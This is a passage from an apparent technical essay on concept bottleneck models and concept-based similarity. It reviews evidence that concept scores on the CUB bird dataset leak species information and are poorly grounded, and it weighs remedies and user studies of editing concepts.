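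Koh and colleagues rely on this kind of check, treating high concept accuracy on held-out images as evidence that the scores line up with the true concepts. They also trained linear classifiers to predict the same bird concepts from an ordinary network's activations. These classifiers were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a bottleneck model. Training a network to predict named concepts therefore does make its scores match those concepts more closely.

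This reply works only if the human labels describe what each photograph shows and the extractor bases its answers on the right evidence. The second requirement is called grounding. A grounded score for "dark wing", for example, depends on the wing. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can score well on a skewed validation set by learning misleading correlations. Saralajew and colleagues examined both requirements in their audit of CUB.

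### What counts as a correct concept

Most work on CUB uses by-class labels, which Koh and colleagues created by majority vote because the original annotations were noisy. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow is labelled as having black wings. The vote removes many individual mistakes, but it also removes the differences between birds of one species. In the earlier species with red-capped males and bar-winged females, if 60% of the photographs show males, every female is labelled as having a red cap and plain wings.

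By-instance labels are the original marks for each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, which leaves about 20 disagreements per photograph across the 112 concepts. Keeping only the marks that annotators were sure of discarded nearly half of the pairs and raised agreement to just 84%, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the disagreement.

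The disagreements have several sources. A bird's legs may be hidden in the photograph, while the species list gives their colour. A feature may appear in only a minority of a species' photographs, so the majority vote leaves it off the species list. The annotators also made mistakes, such as marking body and tail concepts on photographs that show only a head. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had marked a concept that the species list omits.

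An extractor that reported exactly what the annotators saw would agree with the by-class labels about 82% of the time, but standard models reach about 95%. They can do this only by predicting what is typical of the species, including features that the photograph doesn't show. An extractor that recognised the species and output its whole list of concepts would score 100%. Some of the disagreement is annotator error that a careful observer would avoid, so 82% is not a sharp boundary. But on CUB, a concept accuracy far above it is a warning sign, although papers usually report it as a success.

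Species accuracy supports the same conclusion, since bottleneck models often exceed 70% although the by-instance labels support only 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as the middle of an approximate reference range. A photograph shows shades that a yes/no label leaves out, so some of the extra accuracy could come from legitimate evidence. Saralajew and colleagues ran further tests to find out how much.

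### Two birds that are alike because a network recognised them

By-class labels do particular harm to a similarity measure. Let s(x) be the species that the extractor recognises in photograph x, and let L be the table of species lists. If the extractor only looks up lists, the distance between a query x and a stored photograph z is

$$d(x,z)=\sum_j \big|L_j(s(x))-L_j(s(z))\big|$$

This formula depends on the photographs only through s, so any two photographs that the extractor assigns to the same species are at distance 0, whatever they show. The nearest neighbours are then the photographs that the network has already put in the same class, and the vote returns the network's prediction. The concepts contribute nothing to the classification, but the explanation would still list 112 matching properties.

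Suppose the query shows a gull from behind and the nearest stored photograph shows one facing the camera. The program reports that both have a hooked beak, although the beak is hidden in the query. The lookup gives both photographs the same concepts, but if the annotators' marks for each differ from the species list on 20 concepts, the two sets of marks could differ from each other on as many as 40.

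The explanation is most misleading when the label is wrong. If the extractor mistakes a tern for a gull, it outputs the gull's concepts, and the program finds stored gulls that match on nearly every concept. A person would then see a long list of matching concepts that support the wrong label.

Real extractors don't follow the lookup exactly, since their scores vary within a species. The question is how close they come to it.

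### Shrinking what the extractor can see

If a "dark wing" score depends on the wing, the extractor should be able to compute it without the rest of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with BagNets, image networks in which each feature depends on one small square of the image. Their model computes a score for each concept at every position and keeps the highest. They trained it on by-class labels, froze the scores, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from them. The classifier had no other input, so its accuracy measures how much information the scores contain about the species. The table gives percentages for images 224 pixels wide.

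| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Replacing the whole image with 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image's area, lowered concept accuracy by five points and species accuracy by 29. The team concludes that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the local patch.

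Part of the fall may come from losing legitimate evidence. A wing pattern can be larger than 33 pixels, so a small patch hides some of it, and the falling concept accuracy suggests that this happened. BagNet and ResNet50 may also differ in more than how much of the image they can use at once, as the team acknowledges. The sweep is good evidence that context matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that context accounts for exactly 29 points.

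Training on the species label adds more hidden information to the concept scores. When the team trained the 33-pixel model on concepts and species together, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The team also looked at how an ordinary bottleneck model calculates its scores. The raw score for concept i is

$$s_i(x)=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

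Here g(x) is the image's embedding, w_i is the learned vector for concept i, and θ_i is the angle between them, which measures how well the image fits the concept. The length of g(x) is the same for every concept in a photograph, so a longer embedding makes all of the photograph's raw scores more extreme. In the audit, the lengths of g(x) and w_i accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores and the angle for 0.3%.

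A distance over raw scores would inherit this problem. Suppose two photographs fit beak, wing and crest equally well, but the second embedding is twice as long, so the scores are (2, −1, 1) and (4, −2, 2). The L1 distance is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the explanation would attribute it to the beak, wing and crest, although the photographs differ in none of them. When the team fixed both lengths so that only the angle counted, concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

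### A wing score that depends on the head

With 33-pixel patches, researchers can find the patch that produced a score. Saralajew and colleagues used the part locations in CUB to check whether this patch lay within 34 pixels of the body part that the concept names. They counted only concepts that were present and that the model predicted as present. The table gives the share of scores that passed this check, for models trained on each kind of label.

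| Part the concept names | By-class labels | By-instance labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

After by-class training, the model got many of its body, wing and tail scores from the head. This was a sensible strategy because every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, and the head is often the best clue to the species. By-instance labels weaken this strategy because they vary within a species, and the head doesn't show whether the tail is visible in a particular photograph.

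The result also qualifies what the sweep shows. The 33-pixel model reaches 43%, close to the 37.5% that the annotators' labels support, and the team says the model's scores carry roughly as much species information as the annotations. But the information may differ, because much of the 43% seems to come from heads, through scores named for other parts.

In a last test, the team blurred the body part named by a concept and measured how far the concept's score fell. This test works for any model, including the concept embedding model (CEM) from the earlier accuracy comparisons. Blurring the right part lowered the CEM's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031. The CEM still changed its predicted species in 19.4% of these cases, so the blurring affected its predictions while barely changing the scores shown to a person.

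A probability close to 1 can change very little even when the raw score behind it changes a lot, so 0.034 may understate how strongly the network responded. But a distance over soft scores depends on the probabilities. Two copies of one photograph, one with the wing blurred out, would be about 0.03 apart on a wing concept, and the program would still report that their wings match.

The 33-pixel model responded much more when the team blurred the named part. Its scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average. They fell by 0.755 for concepts about the head and 0.135 for the others, which fits the localisation results.

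### Earlier warnings

Researchers had suspected this for years. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a network's output. The influential pixels for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and several kinds of map for "leg colour" missed the leg. The evidence was a set of example images, and the researchers doubted that such maps suit concept models.

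To measure this, Huang and colleagues found the most influential point for each concept in an image, drew a 90 × 90 pixel box around it, and checked whether the named body part was inside. Across eight image networks, ordinary bottleneck models passed this check between 11.7% and 26.2% of the time. In one example, the model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after the researchers removed the bird's head from the picture.

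Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, masked parts of the image instead of using saliency maps. On CUB, hiding a concept's own region, such as the tail for tail colour, changed an ordinary model's score for that concept by 0.113 on average. Hiding the region of an unrelated concept changed it by 0.107, almost as much.

They also show why an extractor can predict a concept accurately without using the part of the image that shows it. Suppose ten other features of a bird each predict the tail colour with 98% accuracy whenever they appear, and each appears in 30% of photographs, independently of the rest. The chance that none appears is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. An extractor that ignored the tail could then be wrong about its colour less than 5% of the time. Raman and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, in which the error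 shrinks as the number of related concepts grows.

In their artificial images, each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the other positions. Masking a concept's own region moved an ordinary model's score by 0.5, while masking another region moved it by 0.052. Ordinary extractors can therefore be well grounded when the training data contain no shortcut, which supports the idea that correlated labels cause much of the trouble on CUB. A CEM did worse even on these images (0.380 against 0.355). When the researchers searched for the pixel changes outside a shape that would disturb its score most, they could move the ordinary model's score by nearly the full range. Normal photographs don't contain such changes, but the result shows that the score never depended on the shape alone.

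### When no person labels the concepts

The reply to the objection depends on having human labels to compare the scores with. Many recent systems are designed to avoid collecting them. They use a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, to label the concepts, and then train the extractor on the model's labels.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three such labellers against human labels. All three used the human concept list, so any failure came from the labelling rather than the choice of concepts. CLIP scores how well an image fits a phrase, Grounding DINO draws a box around what the phrase describes, and LLaVA answers a question about the image.

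The quality of the labels varied widely between datasets. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (the share of its positive labels that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of true positives that it found). On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, LLaVA was the best labeller, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-drawn objects, CLIP had the best precision, at 0.32. This is surprising, because red and blue shapes seem easier to recognise than beaks. The team suggests that the artificial scenes are unlike the images the models learned from.

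Next, the researchers trained bottleneck models on the labels. The table gives each model's score for the final label, then its score for the concepts. Both scores have a maximum of 1. The concept score is an AUC, for which guessing normally gives 0.5, but several values fall far below that, so they are best used to compare models with each other.

| Who labelled the concepts | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
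|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| CLIP (label-free method) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CUB, the label-free method predicted the species almost as well as the model trained on human labels, but predicted the concepts far worse. On CelebA, the label predictions were at least as good with every labeller, but the concept predictions were always worse. A similarity system with the same problem would find good neighbours but give bad reasons for choosing them. A designer who checked only whether the neighbours had the right label would not notice.

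Grounding DINO on CUB is the encouraging exception, but the reference labels may weaken this evidence. The 112-concept version of CUB normally comes with by-class labels. If Debole and colleagues used those as the reference, close agreement would not show that Grounding DINO had based its labels on each visible part, for the same reason that 95% concept accuracy doesn't.

These labellers were small or already old in 2025. Current models would probably label better, and the team mentions that larger ones might too, though they would need more computing. The designer would still have no independent check on the labels unless people labelled a sample by hand. Good labels also don't guarantee that the extractor trained on them will base its concept scores on the right part of the input. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jeon and others in which label-free models kept 87% to 90%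 of a concept's score after the researchers deleted the region the concept described.

### Three partial remedies

Local features are the most direct remedy. If each score can depend on only one small patch, the program can print that patch beside the concept's term in the distance. The extractor can still use a head to score a tail, but a person can catch it. Someone who sees a picture of an eye next to "forked tail: 0.9" knows not to trust that term. In the sweep, this restriction lowered species accuracy from 72% to 43%, although the concepts never justified some of the lost accuracy.

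Training on by-instance labels helps concept scores come from the right parts of the image (see the localisation table). These labels are expensive, and CUB's are noisy because only one person marked each photograph. The 33-pixel model trained on them got 74.8% of concepts right, but species accuracy from its scores was only 25%. Tail and leg concepts were still poorly localised, perhaps because those parts are small. Several careful annotators per photograph would help, but labelling 112 concepts in thousands of images that way would be a large project.

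By-instance labels are also not enough if training rewards the concept extractor for something other than matching them. In the knee x-ray data that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists scored the concepts separately for each x-ray. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models on these x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the radiologists' true value for one concept gave an average error between 0.59 and 0.80 grades. A jointly trained model, using its own score for that concept, had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, so its score carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself. Models that learned the concept before the grade had errors much closer to those from the true values. A similarity measure over x-rays should therefore use both by-instance labels and separate training.

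The third remedy replaces the opaque extractor with one that compares image patches to stored examples. In *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks*, Carballo-Castro, Laguna and colleagues (2024) give each concept two sets of example patches from training images, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model scores a concept by how closely any part of the new image resembles these patches. Someone who doubts a "black wing" score can look at the patches the model used for comparison. On CUB, these models got 86% to 88% of concepts right, compared with 96.1% for an ordinary extractor. On AwA2, the set of 50 animals, the best version reached 89.2%, against 90.1%.

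The 88% on CUB is measured against by-class labels, so an extractor that stops guessing concepts from the species should score lower. The drop could reflect better grounding, more mistakes, or both. Only by-instance labels or a masking test could distinguish these explanations.

Huang and colleagues built a similar model with 2,000 learned patch prototypes and trained it to keep its feature map aligned with the image. It passed their box test between 42.4% and 70.5% of the time, about 40 points more than ordinary models on average, with similar or better species accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the researchers located its evidence with its own prototypes and used an approximate method for the older models. In a separate test without this weakness, they blacked out the relevant body part. The new model's concept accuracy fell much further than that of a version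 without the alignment training, as it should if the model had been using that part.

Patch prototypes bring back the original objection on a smaller scale. The program can show that a wing resembles a stored wing patch, but it measures that resemblance between vectors of learned activations, which have no names. The birdwatcher again sees neighbours without knowing why they are near. Her task is easier, though, because she now judges whether two small patches both show a black wing, which most people can do at a glance, instead of whether two whole birds are alike in some unstated way.

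The opacity does move into the extractor, and on CUB the usual models show little sign that naming the concepts limits it. But the names make the scores easier to test. A critic can cover a bird's wing and see whether "dark wing: 0.9" changes, whereas an embedding distance gives her nothing definite to test. Saralajew and colleagues could show that the scores were badly grounded only because the scores had names. Most concept models are published with accuracy figures alone, which can't reveal poor grounding.

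### Recorded features

A distance over a hospital table uses no concept extractor, so no masking test is needed to check whether "age 62" depends on the patient's age. The objection largely disappears when the distance uses only a few such features.

The feature values still depend on how they were measured and recorded. A blood pressure reading depends on the device and on how long the patient had been sitting. "Diabetes: yes" depends on a diagnostic threshold, and a patient just below it counts as completely different on that feature from one just above. "Heart disease: no" may mean that a doctor looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. All of this affects which patients are near each other.

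People can usually state them and argue about them, unlike a network's weights. A hospital can publish its threshold, measure a patient again, or use the blood sugar reading in place of the yes/no diagnosis. Older image systems fell in between. Koh and colleagues contrast concept models with traditional feature engineering, in which people write the functions that calculate features from the raw input. Those functions may be crude, but a programmer can read them.

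Recorded features can also have something like the by-class problem. If a doctor fills in a patient's symptoms after deciding on the diagnosis, she may record what such patients typically have, and two patients will look alike because the same diagnosis shaped both records. A readable distance would show how those symptoms add up, but to find the fault, someone would have to ask when the doctor filled in the form.

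## Can people check and correct such a similarity?

Suppose the doctor's colleagues do ask, and find out that she recorded the symptoms after choosing the diagnosis. If the program compared embeddings, they could do little more than delete the record or retrain the network. With named features, they can lower the weight of the symptoms, replace the recorded values, or remove the symptoms from the distance. They can make each correction for one patient or for all patients, with quite different effects.

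### Three ways to correct a distance

In the three-bird example, halving the wing's weight made A the nearest bird instead of B. If a birdwatcher makes this change for one query, she learns only that the choice depended on the wing. Saving the new weight changes the distance between every pair of birds whose wing scores differ, including distances that had already produced correct labels.

A nearest-neighbour program has no label predictor to retrain, so a user who changes a weight can test the change before keeping it. The program labels each stored example from its nearest neighbours among the others, once with the old weight and once with the new, and lists the examples whose labels change. If the new weight corrects ten labels and spoils thirty, the user should probably drop it. Weights from a regression need more care because the regression sets them together. If two nearly identical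 features each have a weight of 1, a user who raises one to 2 increases the total weight of the property they share from 2 to 3, probably without meaning to.

Correcting a concept score for the query affects only that query, and the weights limit how much it can do. If a user changes the query's score on feature j by δ, no distance can change by more than w_jδ. For two stored cases a and b, therefore,

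$$|\Delta d(x,a)-\Delta d(x,b)|\le 2\,w_j\,\delta$$

where Δd is the change in each distance. Suppose the query's wing score should have been 0.6 instead of 0.5. With the original weights of 1, A moves from 0.4 to 0.3 and B from 0.3 to 0.4, so this small correction swaps them. If B had been ahead by 0.3, a change of 0.1 to the wing could not have altered the order, and the user could have skipped it. The ranking by mismatch in CLPC, the class-prototype method, also tells a user where to start, but only if the true class is known.

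Correcting a stored bird's scores affects every later query that comes near it. If the extractor makes the same mistake on thousands of birds, correcting them one at a time is impractical, and the team would have to retrain the extractor and recompute the stored scores.

Removing a feature is the right correction when nobody can tell what its value should be. If the beak is hidden in the query photograph, setting "curved beak" to 0 would push the query away from every bird with a curved beak. Removing the feature drops its term from every distance, so the distances to the stored birds stay comparable. But all the distances get shorter, so a program that leaves distant cases unlabelled would need a new cut-off.

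Setting a feature's weight to zero removes the feature for all cases, but not all the information it carried. If most birds with a crest also have a long tail, tail length still partly indicates whether a bird has a crest. The problem can be worse with predicted concepts, since the audit of CUB found tail scores that came mostly from the head. In a linear model, the weight can be changed for one class only. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* corrects one mistake by setting a concept's weight to zero for the wrongly predicted class, but this still affects every later image that shows the concept.

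### When a true correction gives the wrong label

A user who corrects a concept score assumes that the rest of the calculation uses the score as a measure of the named property. If it doesn't, an accurate correction can make the classification worse.

In the leakage example, half the birds of each species have curved beaks, which the extractor scores at 0.9 in the first species and 0.8 in the second. Suppose a user sees that a bird of the second species plainly has a curved beak and raises its score from 0.8 to 1. The bird is now 0.1 from the curved-beaked birds of the first species and 0.2 from those of its own, so if nothing else separates the species, the program picks the wrong one. The user was right about the beak, but the stored scores also encode the species, and the new score happens to be closer to that of the wrong one. Rounding the scores of both the query and the stored birds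 would prevent this, but would lower accuracy as described earlier.

By-class labels can cause a larger error of the same kind. In the species with red-capped males and bar-winged females, the list for red cap and barred wings is (1, 0) if most photographs show males. An extractor trained on that list recognises a female's species from some other clue and scores her (0.95, 0.05), close to the stored birds of her species. A user then corrects both scores to match the photograph, giving (0, 1). She is now nearer to a species whose list is (1, 1) than to her own, so the accurate corrections give her the wrong label.

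A correction can also have too little effect. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model should respond less to changes in its named concepts if some information bypasses them. On CUB, supplying the true concept values raised accuracy less for a concept embedding model, which has extra vectors behind its concept scores, than for an ordinary bottleneck model. A distance that included unnamed coordinates could also respond too little to corrections.

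### Simulated corrections

Most published results on correcting concepts come from simulations in which a program, not a person, takes the new values from the dataset's labels. The gains are often large. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that classifies an image from a written caption. For images from the 20 classes it most often got wrong, the researchers added the top concept of the image's true class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs, but choosing the concept required the correct answer.

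*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a person who lowers the scores of concepts that contributed to a mistake, but it applies these corrections only to images that the model had misclassified. A real user would not know which images those were, so she would have to check the correct predictions too, and might make some of them wrong.

Adjusting concept scores can make correct predictions wrong, even when the concept labels used are accurate. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each test image, which increased accuracy on CUB from 76.46% to 83.16%. The change corrected about 830 wrong predictions but made about 440 correct ones wrong. On ImageNet, it changed only 2.67% of the correct predictions.

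Some simulations account for people's limited effort. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), for example, caps the number of concepts a person may correct per image. The simulated person still never makes a mistake or loses interest, so these results are best read as what a model could gain from a perfect and patient user.

### What people did with editable concepts

The largest test with real users is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 705 people in two studies. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and predicted the label with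 a linear method (logistic regression) rather than nearest neighbours.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support. The table gives the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 76 | 73 |
| The model's label | 81 | 79 |
| The label and the concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The label and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

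In both studies, people who saw the concepts did clearly better than people who had no help. The differences between people who saw only the model's label and people who also saw the concepts were too small to rule out chance, as was any gain from letting people change the concepts. The concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

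About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which was only just significantly better than the label alone (p = 0.049). The paper's claim that concepts can beat unexplained AI support in overall accuracy rests on this comparison. But people who edit may also be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That is a fair point, but extra care may help more with sparrows, where the concepts are visible.

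People often changed concept values that were already right. On sparrows they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. On emails, where the concepts are more a matter of judgement, they changed 22% and 9%. If an extractor got 54 of 60 values right, people would correct two mistakes and introduce nearly three at the sparrow rates, and correct about one and introduce about five at the email rates. At these rates, editing improves the list of concepts only if more than about 13% of the values start out wrong for sparrows, or 29% for emails. Some edits were probably experiments that people later reversed, so the real balance may be better.

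The sparrow study also avoided the grounding problem, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. Users of an ordinary CUB model could not count on having such photographs or labels.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier studies that used a small neural network as the label predictor, so their models were neither linear nor neighbour-based. In one, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images. Seven of them made 93 changes to concept scores in total, only 14 of which altered the model's label. The changes maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but mostly did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. The participants who changed scores were right 78.6% of the time,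 and the others 78.0%.

In the other study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. They made better moves when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the advice. Editing the concepts brought no significant improvement, and 29 of the 52 players who could edit them never did. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models and people gave the concepts different importance, which is the danger described above in a real setting.

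The number of edits fell as both studies went on. Furby and colleagues think participants had learned how the model worked and no longer needed to experiment. The Blackjack results support this, because players kept making about two edits per move when the model had misread the cards. For the skin images, tiredness would explain the fall just as well.

Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier system that recommended documents based on a list of concepts that readers could edit. The edits improved its recommendations by 20% to 47%. People may be better at correcting descriptions of their own interests than descriptions of birds.

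### Studies that used neighbours

*CoProNN*, the method that explains a classifier's labels with neighbouring concept images, includes a user study in which people identified wild bees from ten photographs. The classifier labelled eight correctly, so anyone who always accepted its label would have scored 8. The analysis covered 75 people, after excluding those with fewer than four correct answers. The 34 who saw the label and the concepts got 8.24 right on average, and the 41 who saw only the label got 8.05. Scores within each group varied so much that chance could easily produce this gap of 0.19.

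When the classifier mislabelled a photograph, people followed it 16 times out of 68 (24%) if they saw the concepts and 24 times out of 82 (29%) if they didn't. The difference is in the same direction as in the email study, but the numbers are small. The neighbours didn't affect the label, and participants couldn't change anything.

*Explainable artificial intelligence for breast cancer* (Lamy, Sekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does recommend a treatment from its neighbours. It uses recorded features, with no concept extractor. The program finds earlier patients similar to a new one and shows them as the columns of a chart. A box stretches across the columns of patients who share a value, such as an age between 48 and 63. Its colour indicates the treatment suggested by those patients' cases, and it is grey if the new patient doesn't share the value. More informative features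 get taller boxes, and the program recommends the treatment whose colour covers most of the chart.

A doctor can therefore see which features the patients share and how much each one counts. If she thinks tumour size is irrelevant for this patient, she can ignore its box and look at the remaining colours. This corrects the comparison for one patient but does not change the program.

On three public datasets, with 286 to 830 patients each, the chart's rule was about as accurate as ordinary k-NN. The seminar slides *Intelligence artificielle explicable pour le cancer du sein* (Lamy, 2020) report a test in which 11 clinicians gave the system an average of 3.7 out of 5. They found it most useful for complex patients whom the guidelines don't clearly cover, but some of the retrieved patients were not very similar to the new one because the database had too few cases. The slides report no comparison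 group and no count of better decisions. Even with a corrected distance, the program would still recommend what doctors prescribed in the past, which Lamy points out may not have been the best treatment.

Studies of this kind are rare, as Gates, Leake and Wilkerson note in *Cases are King*, their own study of how the presentation of past cases affects people's opinion of the explanations. None of the studies above let people edit a distance over named concepts and then measured whether the labels improved. Some of the findings about people probably apply to such a distance, since whether users edit at all, and whether they can tell a wrong score from a right one, depends more on the concepts and the screen than on the formula. The effect of an edit on the label does depend on the formula. In a linear model, correcting one concept with a large weight can change the label. With equal weights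 and hard scores, correcting one concept changes the gap between the new case's distances to two stored cases by at most 2, so a user may have to correct several before the label changes.
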